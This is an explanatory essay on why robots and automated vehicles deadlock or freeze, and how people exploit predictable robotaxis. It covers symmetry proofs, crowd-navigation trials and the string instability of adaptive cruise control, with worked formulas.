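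Stopping before choosing helps. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down as a continuous function of how close he will come to it, and stop if necessary. He may then take a long time to choose left or right, but he won't hit the tree. Computer designers also use extra time. A circuit that has to register whether a signal arrived before or after a clock tick sometimes gets stuck at an in-between voltage, and the chance that it is still stuck falls exponentially with the time allowed.

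Lamport discusses several limits of the principle. It depends on continuity, which no experiment with finite precision can confirm. It does not apply when the inputs already fall into clearly separate ranges, as the stored bits in a computer do. It implies only that a decision may take a long time, not that any particular decision will. Lamport considered it an open question whether this kind of indecision has ever caused an accident at a railway crossing.

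The principle implies that if the rescue robot, A, can reach only one of two people in time, it will reach neither from some starting positions, even with a commitment rule. It does not establish how common those positions are. A did not get stuck the way the ass does, because its program produced a definite action every half second. It failed in 14 of 33 runs mainly because it lacked memory, and a better rule might make such failures too rare to observe.

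### Two robots with the same rule

Lamport also applies his principle to two people who walk towards each other and have to pass on the left or the right. For two robots with the same rule, a stronger result follows that doesn't depend on continuity.

Two identical robots face each other from opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for only one, and both are programmed to go through. They are equally far from the doorway, and the floor is the same on both sides. At each step, they can move forward, wait or back away. Their rule is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. The claim is that after any number of steps, the robots have identical memories and are in mirror-image positions.

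- At the start, this is true by assumption.
- Suppose it is true after *n* steps. Each robot then senses exactly what the other does, so both have the same readings *s* and the same memory *m*. The shared rule *f* gives both the same action and the same new memory. Equal moves from mirror-image positions lead to mirror-image positions, so the claim is also true after *n* + 1 steps.

By induction, it stays true forever, so one robot can never go through while the other waits. Either both wait, both back away, or both drive into the doorway and meet. A more sophisticated rule would not help, because the proof holds for every deterministic *f*, including a frozen neural network.

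Real robots never match so exactly. A slipping wheel or a slightly different sensor reading gives one of them a different input, so the proof no longer applies. Their behavior then depends on whether the rule magnifies or cancels the difference.

A standoff between two driverless taxis, reported in August 2026, resembled the case of the robots at the doorway. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026) shows two Waymo cars blocking each other's turns in Miami Beach. According to the Miami New Times, the cars stood near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic built up behind one of them, until one of the two turned right. The video is 21 seconds long, and the date of the standoff is unclear. Waymo did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions, and the cause is not publicly known. The cars may have been following the same rule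 and waiting for each other, but the video does not rule out other explanations, such as a separate fault in one car.

### Deadlock and its remedies

Engineers call a state in which each robot waits for another, so that none moves, a deadlock. It can occur even when the robots are not identical. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved this for a common method of avoiding collisions. Each robot has a simple program that drives it towards its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. A safety filter then changes the velocity as little as possible while limiting how fast two robots may approach each other. If *D* is the distance between them and *Dₛ* the smallest distance allowed, the filter uses

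*h* = *D*² − *Dₛ*², with the condition d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the robots may use up their spare distance. The closer they get, the more slowly they must approach, so *h* never falls below zero. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

When two robots approach head-on, each with its goal beyond the other on the same straight line, they at first drive as if alone. Then the filter begins to slow one of them, and later both. Once it is slowing both, *h* shrinks exactly as fast as the condition allows, so *h* = *h*₀ exp(−*γt*), where *h*₀ is the value of *h* at that moment. The distance approaches *Dₛ* and the robots come to a halt. Neither steers aside, because the robots and their goals, and therefore all the velocities, lie on one line.

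Grover and her colleagues proved that the deadlock happens however strongly each robot's program drives it towards its goal, so making one robot more aggressive than the other is not enough to prevent it. They proved a similar result for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side. In an experiment with three small Khepera robots, somebody had to step in to end the deadlock.

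The safety property holds throughout, because the robots never come closer than *Dₛ*. At the end they stand still, since any move towards their goals would break this condition. A safety guarantee therefore does not ensure that the robots ever reach their goals.

One remedy is to give the robots an order of priority. If each robot stores a different number and the lowest goes first, the robots at the doorway no longer have equal memories, and the induction fails at its first step. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses priority only when robots stall, which its program detects by checking whether the forces on a robot nearly cancel. The selected robot then heads straight for its goal without avoiding the other robots, which only keep out of its way. All the robots still avoid people. An observer who knows the ranking can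 predict which robot goes first, but someone has to set the ranking and give each robot a different rank.

Robots can also break a tie without a ranking by choosing at random. If each of the two robots at the doorway tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait, and both back off after a clash, then exactly one goes in half of all rounds. The chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. This works only if the tosses are independent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula, and if two robots start it from the same number, they will always get the same results and the induction still applies. Even with independent tosses, nobody can predict which robot will go first. Small random nudges can also free robots from the head-on deadlock, but Grover and her colleagues rejected them because nothing guarantees that the robots won't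 get stuck again. They instead developed a method for leaving a deadlock and proved that the robots reach their goals.

A shared turning direction works even if the robots remain identical and deterministic. When two robots meet in a wide corridor and both turn right, they move to opposite sides and pass. Their movements no longer mirror each other, because the mirror image of a right turn is a left turn. The convention doesn't help at a doorway with room for only one robot, since the robots have nowhere to turn. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of methods for tight spaces, notes that the right-hand rule resolves deadlocks but can be unfair and lead to less efficient routes.

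A fixed convention does not account for which side is shorter each time. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, instead trained a program to choose how robots pass one another, using a numerical measure of how their paths wind around each other. In simulations and on real robots, the program did better than the methods they compared it with, particularly in crowded and symmetrical situations.

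Some operators do nothing to prevent deadlocks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this the "ostrich algorithm" and gives the example of a warehouse whose maintenance team restarts any vehicles that get stuck. This can be cheaper than prevention if deadlocks are rare and a technician is close by. At a public junction, though, the stuck vehicles also hold up everyone behind them.

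## A robot in a crowd, and people who learn its rule

A robot can also get stuck when everyone around it is human and willing to let it pass. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours while people in the same crowd get through.

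### Why the robot stops

The planners that Trautman and Krause criticised first forecast where each pedestrian would go, as if the robot were not there, and then looked for a path that avoided all the forecast positions. A common forecasting method, the Kalman filter, can assume that a person keeps the same velocity apart from small random accelerations. It also calculates the region in which the person might be, which grows the further ahead it forecasts without a new measurement.

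Suppose a person fills a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres, and the uncertain region extends a further *u* metres for every second of forecast. Two people are walking with their centres *s* metres apart. A robot half a metre wide can plan to pass between them *t* seconds from now only if

*s* > 2(0.25 + *ut*) + 0.5 = 1 + 2*ut*

If *s* is 3 metres and *u* is 0.3, the gap closes for any plan that reaches it more than 3.3 seconds from now. If a better forecaster reduces *u* to 0.1, the gap stays open for ten seconds. Many researchers therefore tried to improve the forecasts, and Trautman (2013) accepted in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that this works in sparse crowds.

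Even with a perfect forecast (*u* = 0), *s* must be more than one metre. Four people, each half a metre wide, now walk side by side towards the robot along a corridor three metres wide, with gaps of 20 centimetres between them and at the walls. Their centres are 0.7 metres apart, so the planner finds no path, however accurate its forecast. Trautman gave people walking shoulder to shoulder as a very common example of this. The robot has to go round such a group, even if the people in it would have let it through.

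*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces a page containing a more general version of the argument. A planner that knew the future exactly would always choose the path with the lowest penalty, which includes the risk of collision. No planner without that knowledge can have a lower average penalty. In a dense crowd even this minimum can be too high, so better forecasts of individuals cannot solve the problem.

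These forecasts are perfect only for people who ignore the robot. In the corridor, the two people in the middle could each step 20 centimetres outwards and the two at the sides could each step 10, widening the middle gap from 20 to 60 centimetres. The planner treats people as part of *w*, the events the robot can't influence, but people react to the robot and so are part of the closed loop.

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast everyone's path together, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the formula:

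probability of a set of paths = (1/*Z*) × *ψ* × (product of the probabilities of the individual paths)

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The term *ψ* represents mutual avoidance and is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of walkers at every future moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d* / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − *α* when they meet. The program looks for the most probable set of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that set. Then the program measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation.

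If the robot drives on and all four people in the corridor keep straight, *ψ* is tiny. If each person shifts a little, the individual paths are slightly less probable but *ψ* is much larger, so this set of paths can score higher overall. When it does, the robot drives towards the gap it predicts will open.

In the joint forecast, the robot and the people both adjust their paths to make room for each other. In their slides, Trautman and Patel reject the simpler assumption that everybody gives way to the robot, because it implies that the robot can control the crowd, which would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous.

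### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

Trautman and his colleagues tested the idea in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A wheeled Pioneer robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd, across a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The area usually held between five and thirty people. Nobody told them how to behave, but signs at the doors warned of a robot and of filming. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd and passed on data about the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The robot was almost invisible to people in a crowd when it had just a camera and a laptop on top, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

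They attempted about 800 runs over three months and completed 488. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Such a run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts for each person | 126 | 63% |
| Mutual avoidance, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
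| Mutual avoidance, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive (straight ahead, slow down or stop) | not given separately | none, by design |
| Six human operators with remote controls | 85 | none, by definition |

The second row is the best test of the theory. Its planner was safer than the one in the first row, even though the first planner had a more detailed model of individuals that allowed for several possible goals. Trautman and his colleagues concluded that modelling cooperation matters more than forecasting individuals well.

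The headline figures exaggerate the difference, however, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. In the paper's counts by density, 58 of the 126 runs with separate forecasts fall in the four densest groups, compared with 21 of the 108 runs in the third row. Applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the first planner's crowds raises the 19% to about 32% and the 28% to about 42%. After this adjustment, mutual avoidance halves the failures at best, rather than cutting them by two thirds. These figures are rough because some groups contain only two or three runs.

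Every planner did badly in the densest crowds. In this cafeteria, people were shoulder to shoulder at a density of one person per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all five mutual-avoidance runs with several goals were unsafe, and the human operators found steering extremely difficult.

The planner with separate forecasts found no safe path through the middle of the room. It seldom stopped, but crept along the walls, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The reactive planner forecast the crowd's movement ten times a second, looking half a second ahead because the robot needed that long to stop. It then chose the highest safe speed, up to 0.3 metres per second. Above 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. Like the deadlocked robots, which never came closer than the permitted distance, it followed its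 safety rule in every run, but it could not cross a busy room.

The operator's presence probably affected the crowd, as the paper acknowledges. The trials also took place in one cafeteria, and the model of people's goals came from data on that room.

People reacted to the robot's behaviour as well as its position. When the mutual-avoidance planner detected an imminent collision, the robot stopped moving forward but kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. One customer noticed this and moved round with it, always staying in front. The researchers called this the "robot dance". Caltech reported that passers-by generally ignored the robot while it moved with purpose but started to harass it once it paused. A crowd sometimes gathered, and Trautman said that some people tried to force the robot into a corner. A pause made for safety could therefore make it harder for the robot to get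 going again.

### Crowd navigation since then

Other researchers accepted this explanation. *Unfreezing the robot* became a standard reference, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeated the argument that perfect forecasts of individuals are not enough. In *Frozone* (2020), Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues had the robot predict where it might freeze and steer around that area early. They reported over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios.

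Planners that learn by trial and error in simulation can also freeze. In tests that Trautman and Patel describe, one such planner, CADRL, froze. Another, SARL, avoided freezing but collided too often for them to consider it fit for use. A robot can avoid freezing by taking more risks, so a low freezing rate is hard to interpret without the collision rate.

*HiCrowd* (2026) tests a robot that joins a stream of pedestrians going its way, accepting small detours to do so. It froze less often than the methods it was compared with in every setting. In tests that replayed recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the robot, the learned planners, including SARL, had more collisions. Such tests are hard for any planner that expects people to make room, but they are useful because some people in a real crowd are looking at their phones and may not notice a robot.

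*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) presents a method that estimates pedestrians' intentions from camera images. In simulation, the method had the highest success rate of those compared, with clear advantages in dense and narrow scenes. But the paper defines success as a trial without a collision. Taken literally, that would count a trial as a success even if the robot froze, as long as it touched nobody, so the success rate does not show whether the method eliminates freezing.

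Freezing is rarer with the best current methods, but it still occurs in the comparisons that measure it. Their performance in crowds denser than those they were developed for is less certain. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests beyond the densities used in development. The cafeteria results are a reason to run such tests, since a planner that was mostly safe at moderate densities failed every time in the densest groups.

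### A game of chicken with a car that always stops

Joint forecasts assume that people and the robot will each make room for the other. Once people know that a robot always gives way, they may stop making room for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed this for driverless cars using the game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

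The players are a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. The numbers below are invented to show the structure of the game. Going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100 to the pedestrian and −10 to the car. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian walks out** | −100, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

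If the car drives on, the pedestrian does better by waiting, and if it yields, she does better by walking. Suppose she thinks that the car will drive on with probability *p*. Walking out is then worth

−100*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 101*p*

on average, and waiting is worth 0. She should walk only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. With human drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking elsewhere, she may well put *p* above that and wait even when she has the right of way. If she knows that a car always yields, *p* is 0 and walking out is her best reply every time.

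In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) wrote that pedestrians could cross "with impunity" in front of cars that always yield, provided that the car had enough distance to brake. A car that reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour, but 23 metres from 50, so a yielding rule cannot protect someone who steps out 15 metres in front of the faster car.

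Millard-Ball expected dense city centres to have slow cars and streets full of people. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars could cut in front of one another because the other car would brake. He thought cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give pedestrians more street space.

The car's designers could in principle remove the incentive by making the car sometimes drive on when somebody steps out. With these payoffs, it would have to do so in more than 1% of cases. The threat would work only if the car carried it out, which few companies or regulators would accept.

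The argument also holds only if pedestrians can recognise a driverless car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that while such cars share the road with ordinary ones, people who cannot tell them apart may still wait. Waymo's cars carry conspicuous sensors, so this uncertainty probably offers little protection where those cars are common. A single choice between walking and waiting is also a simplification, because the pedestrian and the car can respond to each other as they approach. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, therefore modelled the encounter as a sequence of moves, as a basis for later models that would use real data.

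### What people have done to robotaxis

Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that he wanted to step in front of a driverless car himself but always saw the cars a bit too late. Since then, people in San Francisco have found several ways to exploit the cars' rules.

In July 2023, activists spread a video to get people to put a traffic cone on the hood of an empty robotaxi. The campaign, known as the "Week of Cone", came just before state regulators were due to decide whether to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand (Fortune, 2023). The cones made the cars stop, according to a later article about a crowd that had destroyed a Waymo car (Fortune, 2024). The cones are better evidence of predictability than the attack, because a stranger with no technical knowledge could produce the same response on demand. The attack is little evidence either way, since a mob can wreck any vehicle.

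The software engineer Riley Walz exploited a different rule, the one that sends a car to whoever orders it. One evening in July 2025, 50 people went to what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and ordered Waymos at the same time. According to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDoS Attack* (2025), which reproduces Walz's posts, nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Bedigan (2025) reported that the prank shut down the service in the immediate area. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) reported that rides were unavailable until the next morning. The pranksters did not have to break into any computer, because the system would normally accept each order. The cars piled up only because all the orders came at once.

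These cases show that people learn robots' rules and use them, sometimes as a group. They don't confirm Millard-Ball's more specific prediction that pedestrians will routinely walk out in front of driverless cars, partly because the activists and pranksters also wanted publicity, which ordinary pedestrians usually don't. To test the prediction, researchers would have to count how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars at the same crossings, over a period long enough for people to learn the difference.

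Waymo's experience offers some indirect support. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the cars used to let other drivers go first at stop signs and sit behind double-parked vehicles. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, particularly because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. His explanation fits equally well whether other people were taking advantage of the cars or the cars were merely too slow for the traffic.

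Under the newer rules, a Waymo may cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick pointed out that traffic rules can conflict, since a driver must not cross the line but must not block traffic either. Witnesses also described behaviour that is harder to defend. One car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, and a resident had heard of another that rolled through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

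Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a waiting Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of it. He was surprised and guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. The car's rule may have been fixed that day, but it was no longer the rule he had learned. Each software update can make pedestrians' knowledge out of date without anyone telling them.

### When a predictable robot is a safer one

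In the payoff table, a pedestrian who walks out in front of a car that always yields crosses unharmed, and the passengers have to wait. So a rule that people can exploit may still be very safe, and city planners who want more people to walk might even welcome it. A pedestrian is in danger when she relies on a rule that the car does not follow. If she assumes *p* is 0 but 2% of the cars drive on, walking out has an average payoff of −1.02, which is worse than waiting.

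This is a good reason to make a robot's rule consistent and easy to understand, and it applies indoors too. *Look Further* (2026), a paper on robots in residential buildings, cites a study in which people rated stopping as a robot's most polite and most trusted behaviour and passing them fast as the worst. Its own robot starts to make room from eight metres away, so that the robot and the person can sort out their paths early. But in the cafeteria, Trautman and his colleagues found that a completely stopped robot was hard for people to understand, because it might be waiting for them or switched off. The two findings are compatible if people like stops whose purpose they can see. That purpose is easier to see when a robot halts in a hallway to let one person by than when it halts in the middle of a lunchtime crowd.

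An assertive car can be just as easy to read as a timid one. At a four-way stop, other drivers can predict a car that always takes its turn and never takes anyone else's better than one that sometimes waits for no clear reason. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, but this is the company's own figure, and it does not separate the effect of predictable driving from that of sensors that never get tired. People also can't learn from a car's behavior on ordinary days what it will do when a police officer is waving traffic through or the power is out. During a power cut in San Francisco, Carscoops reported, robotaxis stalled for hours at dark junctions.

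## Automatic cruise control and traffic waves

Knowing how a car responds to one other vehicle is also not enough to predict what a line of such cars will do. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead, usually by radar, and accelerates or brakes to keep a gap that the driver has chosen. It can work smoothly behind a single car, but in a line of cars that all use it, light braking at the front can turn into hard braking at the back, even though every car follows its rule exactly. Engineers call a line of cars "string stable" if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one car to the next.

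### The rule for one car

Carmakers keep their programs secret, so researchers fit a simple rule to the measured behaviour of the cars. *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units* (2019) describes this one as the most commonly used:

acceleration = *a* × (gap − *T* × own speed) + *b* × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

*T* is the time gap, the number of seconds the car would take to cover the gap at its current speed. With *T* = 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second aims for a gap of 30 metres. The constant *a* sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and *b* sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. Real systems also leave a few metres between cars when traffic is stopped, but this does not affect the calculation below.

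With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3 and *T* = 1.5, this rule works well behind a car that holds a steady speed. After a disturbance, the errors in gap and speed roughly halve every three seconds.

### From one car to the next

Now let the speed of the car ahead vary. Write *u* for the difference between its speed and the steady speed of the line, and *v* for the same difference in the following car. The gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*, so differentiating the rule once gets rid of the gap:

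*v″* + (*aT* + *b*)*v′* + *av* = *bu′* + *au*

Suppose *u* rises and falls as a sine wave with a frequency of *ω* radians per second. Once the follower has settled into the rhythm, *v* is also a sine wave of that frequency. Differentiating a sine wave multiplies its height by *ω* and shifts it by a quarter of a cycle, and differentiating it twice multiplies the wave by −*ω*². Each side of the equation is therefore the sum of two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and the heights of such waves combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If *U* and *V* are the heights of the two speed oscillations, then

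(*V*/*U*)² = (*a*² + *b*²*ω*²) / ((*a* − *ω*²)² + (*aT* + *b*)²*ω*²)

The oscillation does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear in both and dividing by *aω*² leaves

*ω*²/*a* + *aT*² + 2*bT* ≥ 2

The first term is tiny for very slow oscillations. If no oscillation is to grow, however slow, the constants must satisfy

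*aT*² + 2*bT* ≥ 2

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a more general condition for any smooth following rule, which reduces to this one in this case.

With the example's constants, the left side is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, so the condition fails. For an oscillation at 0.2 radians per second, or one cycle every 31 seconds, the ratio *V*/*U* is 1.08. If the speed of the car ahead varies by 5 kilometres an hour either way, the follower's varies by 5.4, a difference its driver would hardly notice. But the oscillation grows by 8% with each car, so after ten cars it has more than doubled. Oscillations with a cycle longer than about 21 seconds grow in this way, while faster ones shrink.

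Raising *b* to 0.6 brings the left side to 2.025. The condition now holds, and the same oscillation shrinks by about 3% per car.

The slowdown grows because each car loses distance while it reacts. When the car ahead slows down, the follower is briefly faster and the gap shrinks. Some shrinking is harmless, because a slower car needs a smaller gap. If the gap shrinks by more than that, the follower has to drop below the speed of the car ahead to regain the distance, and the next car then faces a larger drop in speed. When *a* is small, the condition is close to *bT* ≥ 1, so the time gap must be at least 1/*b*, which is roughly the time the car takes to match a new speed. In the example, 1/*b* is 3.3 seconds, more than twice the time gap. A rule that keeps a constant distance at every speed has *T* = 0 and can never satisfy the condition.

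### Tests with cars on sale

The largest early set of road tests covered seven 2018 models from two makers. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which a car with its cruise control on followed another car. The lead car held steady speeds, alternated between two speeds, or slowed briefly and recovered. The researchers used these runs to estimate *a*, *b*, *T* and the sensor delay for each model at its shortest and longest gap settings.

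All seven models were string unstable at both settings. With their fitted constants, *aT*² + 2*bT* was between about 0.3 and 0.9, less than half of what the condition requires. The formula leaves out the delays, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds and make stability harder to achieve.

Gunter and his co-authors then checked one car model on the road. Seven identical cars, all at the shortest gap setting, followed a lead car at 50 miles per hour (80 km/h). When the lead car slowed to 44, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, so the driver had to take over. The fitted rule had predicted that the slowdown would grow, but in the simulation the last car slowed only to about 33 miles per hour.

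*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable at both settings, but that moderately long lines of it would still damp some disturbances. The formula also shows that oscillations above a certain frequency shrink even when the condition fails. A short trial that uses only a fast disturbance could therefore pass a system that would amplify a slower one.

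The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran four test campaigns in 2018 and 2019. In one, at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, a line of five cars was unstable in all conditions. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary, with ten cars from seven brands. On a nearly flat circular surface, a robotic lead car braked from 30 or 40 kilometres an hour and then sped up again. On a second track, the lead car tried to hold a constant speed, and the bends and slopes of the road caused the disturbances.

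| Gap setting | Dip in speed along the line, flat track | Dip in speed along the line, hilly track | Traffic flow lost after a 20 km/h dip, flat track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | more than doubled | grew | 407 vehicles an hour |
| Medium | stayed about the same | not tested | 106 vehicles an hour |
| Long | nearly halved | grew, but less | 4 vehicles an hour |

The last column compares the flow while the line slowed with the flow while it sped up again, in three runs from 40 kilometres an hour.

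The results from the hilly track, which is closer to an ordinary road, are more worrying. In one run with short gaps, a change from downhill to uphill slowed the first car to 26 kilometres an hour and the last to almost 10, without anyone braking to start the slowdown. There were no crashes, but drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times. The researchers, who were in the cars, doubted that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

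AA4CC, a team at the Czech Technical University, recruited car owners through a public call in 2019 and demonstrated the same instability on an airport taxiway. Korbmacher and his co-authors also describe a seven-car drive of almost 500 kilometres on public roads, in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

By contrast, a 2001 simulation suggested that driver-assistance systems in 20% of cars could remove almost all congestion. Such simulations often assumed short response times, but the cars in Hungary typically took 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

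These results don't prove that cruise control is worse than human drivers, who also make waves. Gunter and his co-authors left that question open. The Hungarian test allows an indirect comparison, because a growing wave makes the cars at the back use more energy. On the hilly track, the followers needed 11% to 17% more energy at the wheels than the lead car when people drove, 24% to 29% more with cruise control at short gaps, and 2% to 22% more with cruise control at long gaps. The human drivers received radio warnings of dangerous situations ahead, which may have improved their results.

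The cars in these tests date from 2015 to 2019, and recent research still depends on them. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) uses recordings of 22 cars from the European campaigns and simulates cruise control with constants fitted by Gunter's group. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how lines of cars move, cites earlier road tests as evidence that production systems are not necessarily string stable. These papers show that researchers still take the problem seriously, but they are weak evidence about new cars, whose sensors and software may respond faster.

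Carmakers have had little legal reason to fix the problem. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that cruise control counts as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision, so international safety regulations don't cover it. The first United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, set a minimum time gap but did not require string stability. The minimum was close to the gaps the researchers had just measured. They recommend making string stability a legal requirement, but concede that it would be hard to check in all driving conditions.

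### Longer gaps and quicker responses

Drivers could make many of these systems more stable by choosing a longer gap, but fewer cars would then fit on the road. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, give the greatest possible flow in one lane as

flow = speed / (car length + standstill gap + *T* × speed)

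At 100 kilometres an hour, with cars five metres long and a standstill gap of two metres, a lane can carry about 2,050 cars an hour if the time gap *T* is 1.5 seconds. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the line of cars becomes stable only when *T* reaches about 2.4 seconds, which reduces the lane's capacity by a third, to about 1,360 cars an hour.

The loss on a real road may be smaller, because an unstable line does not keep its theoretical flow. In the Hungarian tests, lines with short gaps carried about 2,000 vehicles an hour at steady speed. After a large drop in speed, they carried no more than lines with medium gaps, which suggests that a medium gap may be a good compromise. The longest gap consistently gave the lowest flow on the flat track.

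Doubling *b* to 0.6 keeps the 1.5-second gap and doesn't reduce the road's capacity. But the ride is rougher, because the car brakes twice as hard for the same difference in speed. The car also responds twice as strongly to measurement errors. If the radar misjudges the difference in speed by half a metre per second, the car needlessly brakes or accelerates by 0.3 metres per second every second instead of 0.15. One of the ten cars in Hungary, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp waves at every setting on both tracks. Its place in the line may have been the reason, and Ciuffo and his co-authors wanted more tests before drawing conclusions.

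A car can also respond earlier if it tracks the second car ahead as well as the first. Radar reflections can reveal a vehicle hidden behind the one in front. Donà and colleagues report that in a test at 110 kilometres an hour, a 2021 Tesla Model 3 used them to respond to the lead car's braking before the car between them, which was very late to react. The researchers then added the second car's gap and speed to the following rule, at half the weight of the first car's. In simulated lines with 14 followers, about 60% of the cars had to use the new rule to keep a disturbance from being larger at the back than at the front.

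They also calculated that, for a typical controller, the new rule could shorten the time gap from 1.75 to 1.05 seconds and raise the theoretical flow from about 1,800 to 2,700 vehicles an hour. But this calculation uses the whole benefit to increase capacity, so each car would amplify the worst oscillation as much as before. A carmaker has to divide the benefit between steadier traffic and shorter gaps.

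### Cars that exchange data

In cooperative adaptive cruise control, a braking car can signal the car behind it by radio, so the follower can respond before the gap visibly shrinks. In a 2014 comparison that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control but string stable with the cooperative kind. In an earlier test with two cars, the radio link allowed a time gap of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds in ordinary systems.

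Cars that communicate by radio still need a gap between them. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in simulations of lines of electric cars on a demanding driving cycle, the lines were stable with a 0.5-second gap, but disturbances grew from car to car with a 0.2-second gap.

Connected cruise control, in which cars exchange data by radio, is the one remedy that could both stop the waves and greatly increase capacity. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites a maximum of about 4,000 vehicles an hour per lane if every car exchanges data, and the flow formula gives a similar figure for a gap of 0.6 seconds. Ordinary cruise control would hardly change capacity. But a car gains nothing from its radio if the car ahead has none. In 2022, Donà and his co-authors described the share of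 connected cars as negligible and listed unsettled technical standards, privacy and cyberattacks among the obstacles.

### One controlled car among human drivers

Some researchers have tried to calm traffic without equipping every car. They built on a 2008 Japanese experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track. The cars started evenly spaced and the track had no bottleneck, but small variations in driving still grew into a traffic jam.

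An American team repeated this on a ring 260 metres round with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could drive itself. According to *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), a wave was present 93 seconds into the first experiment, while people drove all the cars. The researchers later switched on the self-driving car's automatic control, which damped the wave. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back when a person took over the car again at the end, which makes it unlikely that the wave had died out by itself. In other runs, a trained human driver damped the wave, so the effect depends on how the car is driven rather than on automation.

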